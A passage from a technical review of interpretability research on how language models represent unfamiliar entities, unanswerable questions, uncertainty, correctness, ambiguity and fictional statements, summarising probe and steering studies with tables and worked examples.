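Such strong interventions may not show how much these features matter without steering, because a large intervention can change a model's behaviour through routes that it does not normally use. Che and Li therefore used values that occur on real questions. They set the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B to a high but normal value, near the 95th percentile, at the last token of the name. The share of questions the model declined rose by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Raising the feature at the same token to the level reached in the original steering increased the share by 12 points.

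They also exchanged values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. "Installation" copies a feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity one. "Removal" copies it the other way. Che and Li expressed the results as shares of the natural difference in refusals:

- installation = (rise in refusals about known entities) / (natural difference)
- removal = (fall in refusals about unknown entities) / (natural difference)

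If a model declined 50% of questions about unknown entities and 20% of questions about known ones, the natural difference would be 30 points. If installation raised the rate for known entities from 20% to 23%, it would score 0.1, because 3 points is a tenth of 30.

Che and Li ran the same test on mean-difference directions between known and unknown names. The table shows the results for both.

| What they exchanged | Installation | Removal |
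|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Mean-difference direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Mean-difference direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four single-feature effects was clearly different from zero. The mean-difference directions had larger effects. In Llama, setting the direction to its "unknown" value produced refusals at almost the usual rate, but removing that value changed little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value had a larger effect than setting it.

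Another of their tests used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma's answers were 11.2 points more accurate with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The activation at the name therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but this feature does not carry it. Ferrando's features are useful for steering and for detecting whether the model recognizes a name, but they explain little of the model's ordinary refusals.

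*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between detecting unfamiliar names and controlling refusals. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented entities, such as a country called Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. Yet adding the direction between the two groups' mean activations to the model's activation reduced refusals and made the model invent more answers. This direction was nearly at right angles (cosine −0.06) to another built from words that typically begin a refusal.

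The probe's perfect score probably overstates how well it would do on plausible names, since many of the invented ones sound made up. The failure to steer is also hard to generalise, because Brzezinka controlled refusals in a newer Gemma model with a single direction. Whether steering works seems to depend on the model and on how researchers construct the direction. A direction that detects unfamiliar names well may therefore not control what the model does.

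### Predicting knowledge before the answer

In 2024, Gottesman and Geva used probes on a model's activations for a name to predict how much the model knows about that entity before it generates any text. Ferrando and colleagues report that the probes' output correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about the entity. This approach treats knowledge as a matter of degree, whereas the unknown-entity feature is either active or not.

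Brzezinka explored this idea using the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places, divided into ten equal groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. The invented names followed Polish word patterns and had about as many tokens as the real ones. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe on the last token of a question such as "Who is …?" to distinguish the most popular names from the invented ones. In all four model families, the probes' scores separated real from invented names.

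The probe's scores tracked popularity among the real names only in models with extra training on Polish text, where the average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models it was at most 0.11. The extra training seems to be responsible, because one model's correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 after it. Changing the question from Polish to English made little difference when the probe had been trained on the same names, which suggests that it responds mainly to the name.

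Some of these models often answered incorrectly even about names they registered as familiar. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed names and 68% for the most-viewed. Qwen3-14B also separated real names from invented ones, but it was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of names, and confidently made up the rest of its answers. The scores still helped predict errors in both models after Brzezinka controlled for popularity, but methods that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average.

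### Questions without an answer

A question can also be unanswerable even when every name in it is familiar. A passage about Riga may not mention the year that a question asks for, or a maths problem may leave out a number. As Brzezinka notes, Slobodkin and colleagues found in 2023 that before a model begins its reply, its activations indicate whether the question is answerable.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reduces this signal to a single direction. The paper uses the mean-difference recipe to produce candidate directions and chooses among them by how well each steers the model. A threshold along this direction detects unanswerable questions, and pushing activations along it makes the model abstain. The direction works best on questions that require finding an answer in a given passage, and it transfers somewhat to other kinds of question.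 The paper suggests that better methods may exist for finding a signal that transfers robustly. There may be no general "cannot answer" direction that covers both a passage with missing information and an unfamiliar name.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models which write out their reasoning before answering also distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally, but often answer the unsolvable ones anyway. Activations can therefore indicate that an answer has no basis even when the model gives it confidently.

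### Errors that look like recall

The Karpathy example suggests that a model can fail to detect that it lacks a fact when the name is familiar. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined such errors systematically in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* and argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about a name, regardless of whether the result is true.

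Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model when Chicago is the right answer to a question about him, but it can also lead the model to answer wrongly that he was born there. By contrast, a model that says Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland is relying on little besides the wording of the question.

Cheang and colleagues collected 12,293 answers each from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, because the error then depended strongly on the name, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

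Associated errors closely resembled correct answers. At layer 25 of Llama, the activations at the end of the prompt had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each of these two groups, compared with about 0.5 within the unassociated group. Cheang and colleagues explain that in unassociated errors, little information about the name reaches the end of the prompt, so the activations mostly reflect the wording that the questions share. In the other two groups, information about each subject makes the activations less similar.

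This makes associated errors much harder to detect. A probe on Llama's last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69. In Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability the model assigned to its own answer did not help detect associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.49 in Llama.

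Training the model to decline had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline unassociated questions, it declined 82% of new unassociated questions but only 28% of associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning it on associated errors instead raised refusals to only 33% on new associated questions.

Some of the similarity is expected, because associated errors are defined as those that depend on attention to the name. The researchers also tested their explanation by altering the activations at the name and at the end of the prompt. This affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways, which supports it. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers, but the threshold was strict enough that errors depending moderately on the name counted as unassociated. The share was about 29%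 among the most popular subjects, so a detector tested mainly on obscure names may look better than it would be in everyday use.

An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance, and other work suggests that activations carry information beyond whether the model recognizes a name. In a first-generation Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that distinguished upcoming correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. However, their test combined errors about known and unknown entities, so their result does not contradict Cheang's finding that errors based on strong associations are hard to detect.

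### A known name in an unsupported statement

A model can therefore recognise a name without having support for a particular statement about it. Ferrando's dataset counted an entity as "known" if the model gave two correct attributes, so a model could know a film's director and genre and still confabulate its running time. Recognition also doesn't indicate whether a statement is true, since a model may recognise both names in the false statement "The city of Riga is in Estonia".

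This matters for three-way probes because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train theirs on synthetic statements, whose names are unfamiliar by design. The direction along which their probe separates "neither" statements from true and false ones might capture a general lack of support, or it might mostly capture unfamiliar names. Comparing it with the unknown-entity direction would help decide which. Ferrando and colleagues published before the three-way probe appeared, and Che and Li's audit does not include it, so nobody seems to have made this comparison.

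A first test could measure the angle between the two directions, but Galeone's results show that two directions can be almost at right angles even when both detect invented names. A more informative test would use familiar names in statements that the model has no support for, such as "The number of trees in Riga is even". The unknown-entity feature should stay inactive on "Riga", while a probe that detects lack of support should label the sentence "neither". If the probe labelled such sentences true or false, its "neither" label would mainly indicate unfamiliar names.

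## Uncertainty, ambiguity and correctness as separate signals

Many statements fall between facts a model can recall and claims about names absent from its training data. The training data may contain conflicting population figures for a town, or the model may only weakly associate a singer with a country. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge of this kind, rather than from chance or ambiguous wording. A truth probe can be expected to score such claims near 0.5 only if models represent uncertainty along the truth direction.

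### Where an uncertain claim might lie

If a model represents uncertainty as a position halfway along the truth direction, a truth probe will give uncertain claims a score of about 0.5, and the score will move towards 0 or 1 as the model becomes more certain.

If models represent uncertainty in a direction at right angles to the truth direction, the probe does not detect it. An uncertain claim could then get almost any score, including one typical of a well-known fact.

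Training a linear probe to separate uncertain claims from certain ones could help decide between these possibilities. The certain claims would need to be half true and half false, because if most were true, the probe could do well by using the truth direction itself. If uncertain claims lie halfway along the truth direction, no single cut-off separates them from both true and false claims, and ranking claims by their position gives an AUROC of about 0.5. If there is a separate signal for uncertainty, the probe can separate uncertain claims from certain ones.

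Most of the relevant experiments use questions and answers instead of balanced statements, so they address this only indirectly. They also train probes on four different kinds of label.

| Signal | What the label records | Does the label require knowing the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning | No |
| Verbal uncertainty | How doubtful the answer sounds | No |
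| Correctness | Whether the answer is right | Yes |
| Ambiguity | Whether the wording has more than one reading | No |

### How much sampled answers differ in meaning

Semantic entropy is high when a model gives answers with different meanings to the same question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, calculate it as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
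2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model checks whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Take the share of answers in each group, p₁ to p_K, and calculate the entropy of these shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Suppose a model gives five answers when asked for the capital of Australia: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The first three have the same meaning, so the three distinct meanings have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and H = 0.95. Five different cities would give ln 5, or 1.61. Five answers that all named the same city would give 0, whether that city was Canberra (correct) or Sydney (incorrect).

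Measuring semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, because it requires sampling several. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict from one activation whether a question's semantic entropy was high or low. They used four question-answering datasets and five models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B. For short answers, probes on activations from the end of the answer reached AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse.

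Some of the highest probe scores are misleading. One biomedical dataset contained many yes–no questions, which allow few answers, so a probe could do well by recognising the type of question. A better test changed the model's uncertainty while keeping the question the same. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's output also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

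Kossen and colleagues also compared the semantic entropy probes with probes trained on whether the model's answers were correct. The two kinds predicted wrong answers about equally well on the datasets they were trained on. On a dataset left out of training, the semantic entropy probes had a higher average AUROC, by 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world.

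Later results are less favourable. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, adapted the probes to Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well they predicted wrong answers from the question alone. The AUROCs were 0.67, 0.54 and 0.70 on three trivia datasets, compared with 0.79, 0.65 and 0.71 for semantic entropy calculated from samples. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses such probes in an error detector for models that look up documents, reports a loss of precision of about 10%.

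### How unsure the answer will sound

"Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth", even if the model has the same information in both cases. Ji and colleagues define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. They had Llama 3.1 70B estimate this uncertainty for sampled answers. They applied the mean-difference method to the questions whose answers expressed the most and least doubt, using the last token of each question.

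In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the directions from all three trivia datasets were similar from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful and subtracting it made them more assertive, although the effect was weaker in Qwen. A direction from one dataset also worked on the other two.

Expressed doubt was only loosely related to semantic entropy. Across questions, the correlation ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B on the PopQA dataset to 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B on TriviaQA. Part of the mismatch arises because semantic entropy measures only how much the answers vary in meaning. A model that always replies "I don't know" expresses strong doubt but has low semantic entropy. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions. The mismatch is more harmful when a model gives a different answer each time and sounds sure of every one.

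Ji and colleagues tried to correct this by adding the direction whenever a detector predicted an error. The strength of this addition depended on how far semantic entropy exceeded verbal uncertainty, with both on a common scale. The intervention makes a model hedge or decline, but it does not supply the missing fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of confidently wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, while correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4% and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

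Random directions produced part of the benefit. On the NQ-Open dataset, confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the verbal-uncertainty direction. The difference between the two was small on TriviaQA, where confident errors fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random directions and to 19.0% with the verbal-uncertainty direction.

Semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty nevertheless contain different information. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, semantic entropy alone detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 and verbal uncertainty alone with 0.62, while the two combined reached 0.76.

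### Correct answers and confident misconceptions

If a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia and never hedges, its semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty are both low, but the answer is wrong. Such misconceptions can show whether a probe detects correctness or only uncertainty. Ordinary trivia questions are less useful for this because many wrong answers to them are guesses, which a probe for either signal would flag.

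In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, human-written correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on the last token to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On held-out questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B. The paper uses "confidence" to mean the model's internal representation of correctness, not how sure the model is.

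On four of these models, Cho and colleagues compared the probes with methods based on the model's output, such as semantic entropy and asking the model how likely an answer is to be true. The output methods scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and the probes between 0.80 and 0.94. Semantic entropy usually gives one score per question, so it is poorly suited to distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which may explain part of its low score. The probes' advantage disappeared on three standard datasets, where asking Qwen2 7B about each answer gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 and a classifier based on its activations gave 0.91 to 0.97.

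That classifier compares an activation with the average correct answer, μ_c, and the average incorrect one, μ_i:

score = exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) / (exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖x − μ_i‖))

Here x is the activation after projection onto a few directions chosen for their relation to correctness, and ‖x − μ_c‖ is its distance from μ_c. The projection worked best with two to eight directions, and the classifier then performed about as well as a trained linear probe. But it has the same weakness with "neither" statements as a binary probe. An activation at distances of 1 and 3 from the two averages scores 0.88, and so does one at distances of 11 and 13, although it resembles neither group.

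The direction has a modest influence on model outputs. Without steering, Qwen2 7B answered 56% of held-out TruthfulQA questions incorrectly. Steering towards "correct" lowered this to 52%, and steering the other way raised it to 61%. Steering along random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets at once raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. On a further dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored below chance, but probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The correctness directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine of 0.08.

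This leaves open an explanation like those Levinstein and Herrmann proposed for earlier probes. Many texts discuss popular myths as myths, so a TruthfulQA probe may partly detect that an answer is a well-known misconception. Cho and colleagues ruled out simpler cues, such as answer length, and the probe still worked on unseen paraphrases. However, the paraphrases don't rule out this explanation, because a reworded myth is still a well-known misconception. The models also read answers written by others, so the results may not carry over to answers they generate themselves.

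### Ambiguous questions

In "Where is the bank?", "bank" could mean a financial institution or a riverside. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric rather than epistemic because more knowledge about banks would not settle which one the speaker means.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for directions in models' activations that represent ambiguity. They paired ambiguous sentences with versions rewritten to be clear, then averaged the difference in activations across the pairs. They did this separately for four types of ambiguity, including words with several meanings and sentences with several grammatical readings.

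They then steered seven models along these directions and asked whether each sentence was ambiguous, measuring the answer as

ψ = ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)

A general push towards "yes" would raise ψ equally for every sentence. The researchers therefore calculated selectivity, the effect of steering on ambiguous sentences minus its effect on the clear rewrites. If steering changed ψ by 1.2 on ambiguous sentences and by 0.9 on clear ones, selectivity would be 0.3. Selectivity was generally highest in the lower-middle layers, but the effect was weak.

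Steering could also create doubt with little reason. When asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, a model normally treated the question as clear. With the ambiguity direction added, it called the phrase slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. Nikas and colleagues did not test how well the directions classify sentences as ambiguous or clear, and did not compare them with directions for missing knowledge or difficulty. They say any conclusion about whether models represent ambiguity cleanly is preliminary.

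Some evidence suggests that these signals overlap. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts three directions from Qwen3-4B, one each for abstention due to ambiguous queries, limits of knowledge and safety. The directions are not fully orthogonal and share a common component, so a direction that makes a model decline to answer may not indicate why it declines.

### Missing knowledge when the model has a passage to read

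Users often give a model a document and ask about its contents. A wrong answer may then come from misreading the document or ignoring it. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, measure epistemic uncertainty in this setting by comparing the model with an ideal one that lacks no knowledge or ability. If the ideal model gives each possible next token y the probability P*(y) and the real model gives it P(y), then

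total uncertainty = −Σ P*(y) ln P(y) = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The first term, H(P*), is the entropy of the ideal model's probabilities. It is the aleatoric part, because it remains even with the ideal model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part and measures how far the real model's probabilities are from the ideal ones.

When a model confidently repeats a misconception, its epistemic uncertainty is high under this definition, but its semantic entropy is low because its sampled answers would rarely differ. Suppose the answer is one token, the ideal model gives "Canberra" a probability of 1, and the real model gives "Canberra" 0.05 and "Sydney" 0.95. The aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The entropy of the real model's own probabilities is only 0.20.

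Nobody can observe the ideal model, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it as the same model with a perfect prompt. They prove that the epistemic part cannot exceed a constant times the distance between the two models' final activations. They then assume that three features account for most of this distance, and find a direction for each by contrasting two inputs:

- reliance on the passage: an instruction to look at the passage, and one to use the model's own knowledge
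- comprehension of the passage: the passage with the correct answer added, and the passage alone
- honesty: an instruction to be honest, and one to be a liar.

They used 256 labelled answers to select a layer for each feature and to weight the features by how well each predicted correct answers. The resulting score therefore detects correctness as much as it measures uncertainty. Across three models and three datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, and it beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Mistral 7B on questions about long stories, some of which exceeded the length the model could process. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the method generalised better than a classifier trained directly on activations.

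In some cases, the honesty direction alone predicted errors almost as well as the combination. A model can misread a passage without intending to deceive, so activity along a direction built from "liar" prompts does not show that an answer is a lie.

A method that predicts errors well does not necessarily measure missing knowledge. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, used output probabilities and gradients to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty while models worked through maths and logic problems. The epistemic estimate predicted whether the final answer was correct slightly less well than the aleatoric estimates did.

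### Whether uncertainty has its own direction

None of these studies seems to report the angle between an uncertainty direction and a truth direction, or the correlation between the two scores on the same statements. A single angle might not show whether the signals are separate, since Cho and colleagues found two correctness directions in the same model that were nearly at right angles to each other.

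The indirect evidence favours separate signals that overlap on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues report that probes trained on entropy-based labels failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders and describes its result as a "functional dissociation" between uncertainty and correctness. The two signals can also differ in principle, because a model can have low uncertainty about a misconception as well as about a correct answer.

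Other findings suggest that the separation is incomplete. *U-Space* (2026) uses matched prompts that differ only in whether they contain a problem such as ambiguity, missing information or conflicting evidence. Its direction for general uncertainty was most similar to the directions for words such as "dubious", "suspicious" and "bizarre". These words describe implausible claims as well as uncertain ones, so the direction might partly represent falsehood, although a list of similar words is weaker evidence for this than a measured angle between the uncertainty and falsehood directions would be.

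Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that is related to both confidence and correctness. They built it from conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, by contrasting activations before and after its text satisfies the rule. Activity along this direction separated maths problems where the model usually said its answer was correct from those where it usually did not, with an AUROC above 0.75. It was also higher on average for working code than for corrupted versions of the same code.

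The direction also responds to things unrelated to accuracy. After Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, that word had the highest value among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. These models wrote fewer explanatory comments when told to use the word in names in their code, as they did when steered towards high value. An internal sign of confidence can therefore rise without new evidence for a claim.

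### What a calibrated score would have to satisfy

A truth probe is calibrated if every score s meets this condition:

P(true | score = s) = s

A high AUROC does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a researcher squeezed every score into the range from 0.4 to 0.6 without changing the order, the AUROC would stay the same.

Overall calibration can also hide errors within groups. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 statements, half about familiar names and half about unfamiliar ones. If 45 of the first half and 25 of the second are true, the probe is calibrated overall, but it should have given 0.9 to the statements about familiar names and 0.5 to the others. A probe that ignores a separate uncertainty signal could make this mistake.

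Statements that are neither true nor false complicate calibration. Suppose that of 100 statements with a score of 0.7, 56 are true, 24 are false and 20 are neither. The probe is calibrated for the 80 statements with a truth value, since 56/80 = 0.7, but only 56% of all the statements are true. A three-way probe would need to be calibrated for each label separately. For example, 20% of the statements to which it gives a 0.2 probability of "neither" should be neither.

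Nikas and colleagues tested how closely the probability a model gave its own answers matched how often those answers were right. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B while penalising changes to its activations outside the ambiguity directions. On AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that includes ambiguous ones, this reduced the calibration error from 0.543 to 0.090, where 0 is perfect agreement. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.127, and using random directions instead of the ambiguity directions reduced it to 0.136, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Steering without fine-tuning reduced it only to 0.458.

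Ji and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean agreement between the uncertainty expressed in a model's output and the model's semantic entropy. A model could meet that standard perfectly and still give Sydney as the capital of Australia. Whether any truth probe is calibrated on a mixture of statements that are true, false or neither remains an open question.

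## Fiction and what is true within a story

Facts about the real world don't make statements about fictional places or invented towns true or false, but the fictional places often appear in a model's training data. If a probe treats the two kinds of statement differently, one likely reason is the model's earlier exposure to the fictional names.

In the Batman comics, "Gotham City is in New Jersey" is true and "Gotham City is in Texas" is false. A truth probe might track truth within the story and score the first sentence higher, or it might score both as false because Gotham City does not exist.

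### Fictional and synthetic statements side by side

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard et al., 2025) compares synthetic and fictional statements directly. It takes its true, false and synthetic statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings from earlier work by two of its co-authors, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. It adds fictional statements written with the same templates, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of a berry".

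The fictional cities came from Wikipedia's lists of invented settlements, and the drugs and diseases came from online lists and a book of made-up illnesses. The words came from Roald Dahl's stories and from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages invented for the screen. The researchers removed names that also exist in the real world. They assumed that many of the remaining names appeared in the models' training data, which is probably more likely for Gotham City than for a Dothraki noun.

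The study also included noise (random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations). Because noise has no meaning, it shows how much of a result could come from these statistics alone. The first version of the study covered 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters.

### How far fiction lies from fact

The first test used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the activations of different kinds of statement lie. To calculate it for two lists of equal length, one sorts both, pairs the numbers in order and averages the differences. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6 differ by 1, 2 and 3, so their distance is 2. Dies and colleagues calculated this separately for each number in the last token's activation, then averaged over all the numbers and models. The table shows the average distance from true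 statements.

| Kind of statement | City locations | Medical treatments | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Synthetic | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Noise | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Fictional | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

Synthetic statements are only slightly further from true statements than false ones are, while fictional statements are much further. Dies and colleagues conclude that fiction forms its own cluster in activation space, partly because it appears in non-factual contexts during training.

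The distances alone don't establish that models have a "fiction" label. For city locations, random noise also lies some distance from true statements, though closer than fiction does, and that distance wouldn't show that models have a category for noise. The measure also treats each number in the activation separately, so it can miss differences that depend on many numbers together. For example, true and false city statements are only 0.40 apart, but linear probes separate them well.

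Differences in wording could account for some of the distance in activations. Dies and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring letters in the names and found almost the same pattern in true, false and synthetic statements, but a different one in fiction. They argue that spelling doesn't explain the distance, because the spelling difference was smallest for cities, where the distance was largest. This is a reasonable argument about spelling, but the sentences also differ in how precisely they locate a city. The true examples place cities in countries, while the fictional ones use the most specific place available, such as Rhode Island for Quahog. An activation taken at the end of the sentence could reflect this difference.

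The pattern also varies between models. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, fictional statements lay close to true and false ones. A stronger test would pair sentences with the same ending, such as "Smallville is located in Kansas" and "Wichita is located in Kansas". If a probe trained to tell such pairs apart also recognised fictional drugs, that would be better evidence for a general representation of fiction.

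### Relabelling statements and retraining the probe

The second test asks how much a truth probe changes when researchers change the definition of "true". It uses sAwMIL, the probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad developed for their three labels, but here with only two classes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the probe to separate true statements from everything else, including false, synthetic and fictional statements and noise.
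2. Move one other kind of statement, such as fiction, into the "true" class and retrain the probe on the same activations.
3. Measure how far the truth direction has turned, and count the true test statements whose label has changed.

A retraction is a true statement that loses its "true" label, and an expansion is a true statement that gains it. The count covers only true statements, so each expansion corrects a mistake by the original probe.

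The table shows the share of true statements whose label changed in either direction, pooled over the 16 models. Its percentages are calculated from the paper's counts because some of the printed percentages do not match them (887 of 9,888 appears as 8.2% instead of 9.0%).

| Relabelled as true | City locations | Medical treatments | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4.9% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
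| Fictional | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Noise | 2.9% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Synthetic statements caused the most changes in every domain. In the word meanings domain, 3,233 of the 4,018 changes were retractions, so 47% of the definitions previously labeled "true" lost that label when the probes were retrained. The truth direction also rotated most in this domain, often by nearly 90 degrees.

The researchers relabelled more synthetic statements than fictional ones, which weakens the comparison. The city dataset has 1,752 synthetic statements and 700 fictional ones. Medical treatments offer the fairest comparison, with 1,000 and 804, and synthetic statements still caused about ten times as many changes there. The difference in the number of statements is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

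This may have a simple geometric explanation, because sAwMIL looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. In a two-dimensional example, true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). If fiction lies far away at (0, 10), adding it to the "true" class turns the boundary by only about 6 degrees. If synthetic statements lie at (−0.8, 0.5), close to the false ones, adding them instead turns the boundary by about 68 degrees, because it has to fit between the two groups. A true statement at (0.2, −0.5) then falls on the "false" side, although it was on the "true" side before.

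The model's activations stay the same throughout, and only the probe's labels change. The test shows where the relabelled statements lie relative to the boundary between true and not true. Dies and colleagues describe these changes as beliefs being withdrawn or added, but the test does not show any change in the model's beliefs.

The result also depends on the type of probe. With a mean-difference probe, fiction caused far more changes than synthetic statements did:

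| Relabelled as true | City locations | Medical treatments | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.1% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| Fictional | 23.9% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

We would expect this reversal from a probe based on averages. In the example above, suppose fiction at (0, 10) makes up a fifth of the enlarged "true" class. The class average moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 2), and the direction between the two averages turns by 48 degrees. With the boundary halfway between them, a true statement at (1, 0) scores −0.02 and is no longer classified as true. Dies and colleagues therefore attribute the reversal to the probe and not to the models. That seems right, but it means that the finding that fiction is stable also partly reflects the probe used, sAwMIL.

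### What the current version of the study finds

Dies and colleagues have since revised the study and given it a new title, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability*. The revision replaces the earlier results and differs from them in several ways:

- It adds five larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, for a total of 21.
- It adds a second set of synthetic statements, whose invented names match the spelling patterns of fictional names instead of real ones.
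- It focuses on the retraction rate, which is the number of retractions divided by the number of true statements that the original probe labelled true.
- It adds a test of the models' answers to prompts.

The large effect on the probes has disappeared. Median retraction rates were below 0.02 for city locations, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for word meanings. The next table compares the two versions, using retraction rates from counts pooled over all models.

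| Version and relabelled statements | City locations | Medical treatments | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: synthetic | 2.3% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| First: fictional | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Current: synthetic, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Current: synthetic, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Current: fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Current: noise | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

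The retraction rate for synthetic word meanings fell from 46.8% to about 5%. Several parts of the study changed at once, so it is unclear which caused the drop. For city locations, the order has reversed, and fictional statements now cause more than twice as many retractions as either set of synthetic statements. In most cases, noise causes about as many retractions as meaningful statements do. Little evidence therefore remains that unfamiliar statements disturb a sAwMIL probe much more than fictional ones do.

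The two spellings of synthetic names gave almost the same results. This suggests that spelling has little effect on retraction rates, but it doesn't show what caused the large distances in the first version.

The effects were much larger when the researchers tested the models through prompts. Each model judged statements with a "belief context" of other statements in its prompt. When this context included synthetic statements, models retracted a median of about half or more of the true statements they had previously accepted in two of the three domains. The different kinds of statement ranked in largely the same order with contexts of 20, 50 and 100 statements.

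The two tests measure different things, however. Retraining the probe changes its labels but not the model's activations, whereas a new prompt changes the activations and may also suggest which answers the user wants. A model that rejects a true statement after reading a list of invented ones may be following its context. The result shows that the model's answers change easily, but it provides little evidence about what happens to the truth direction.

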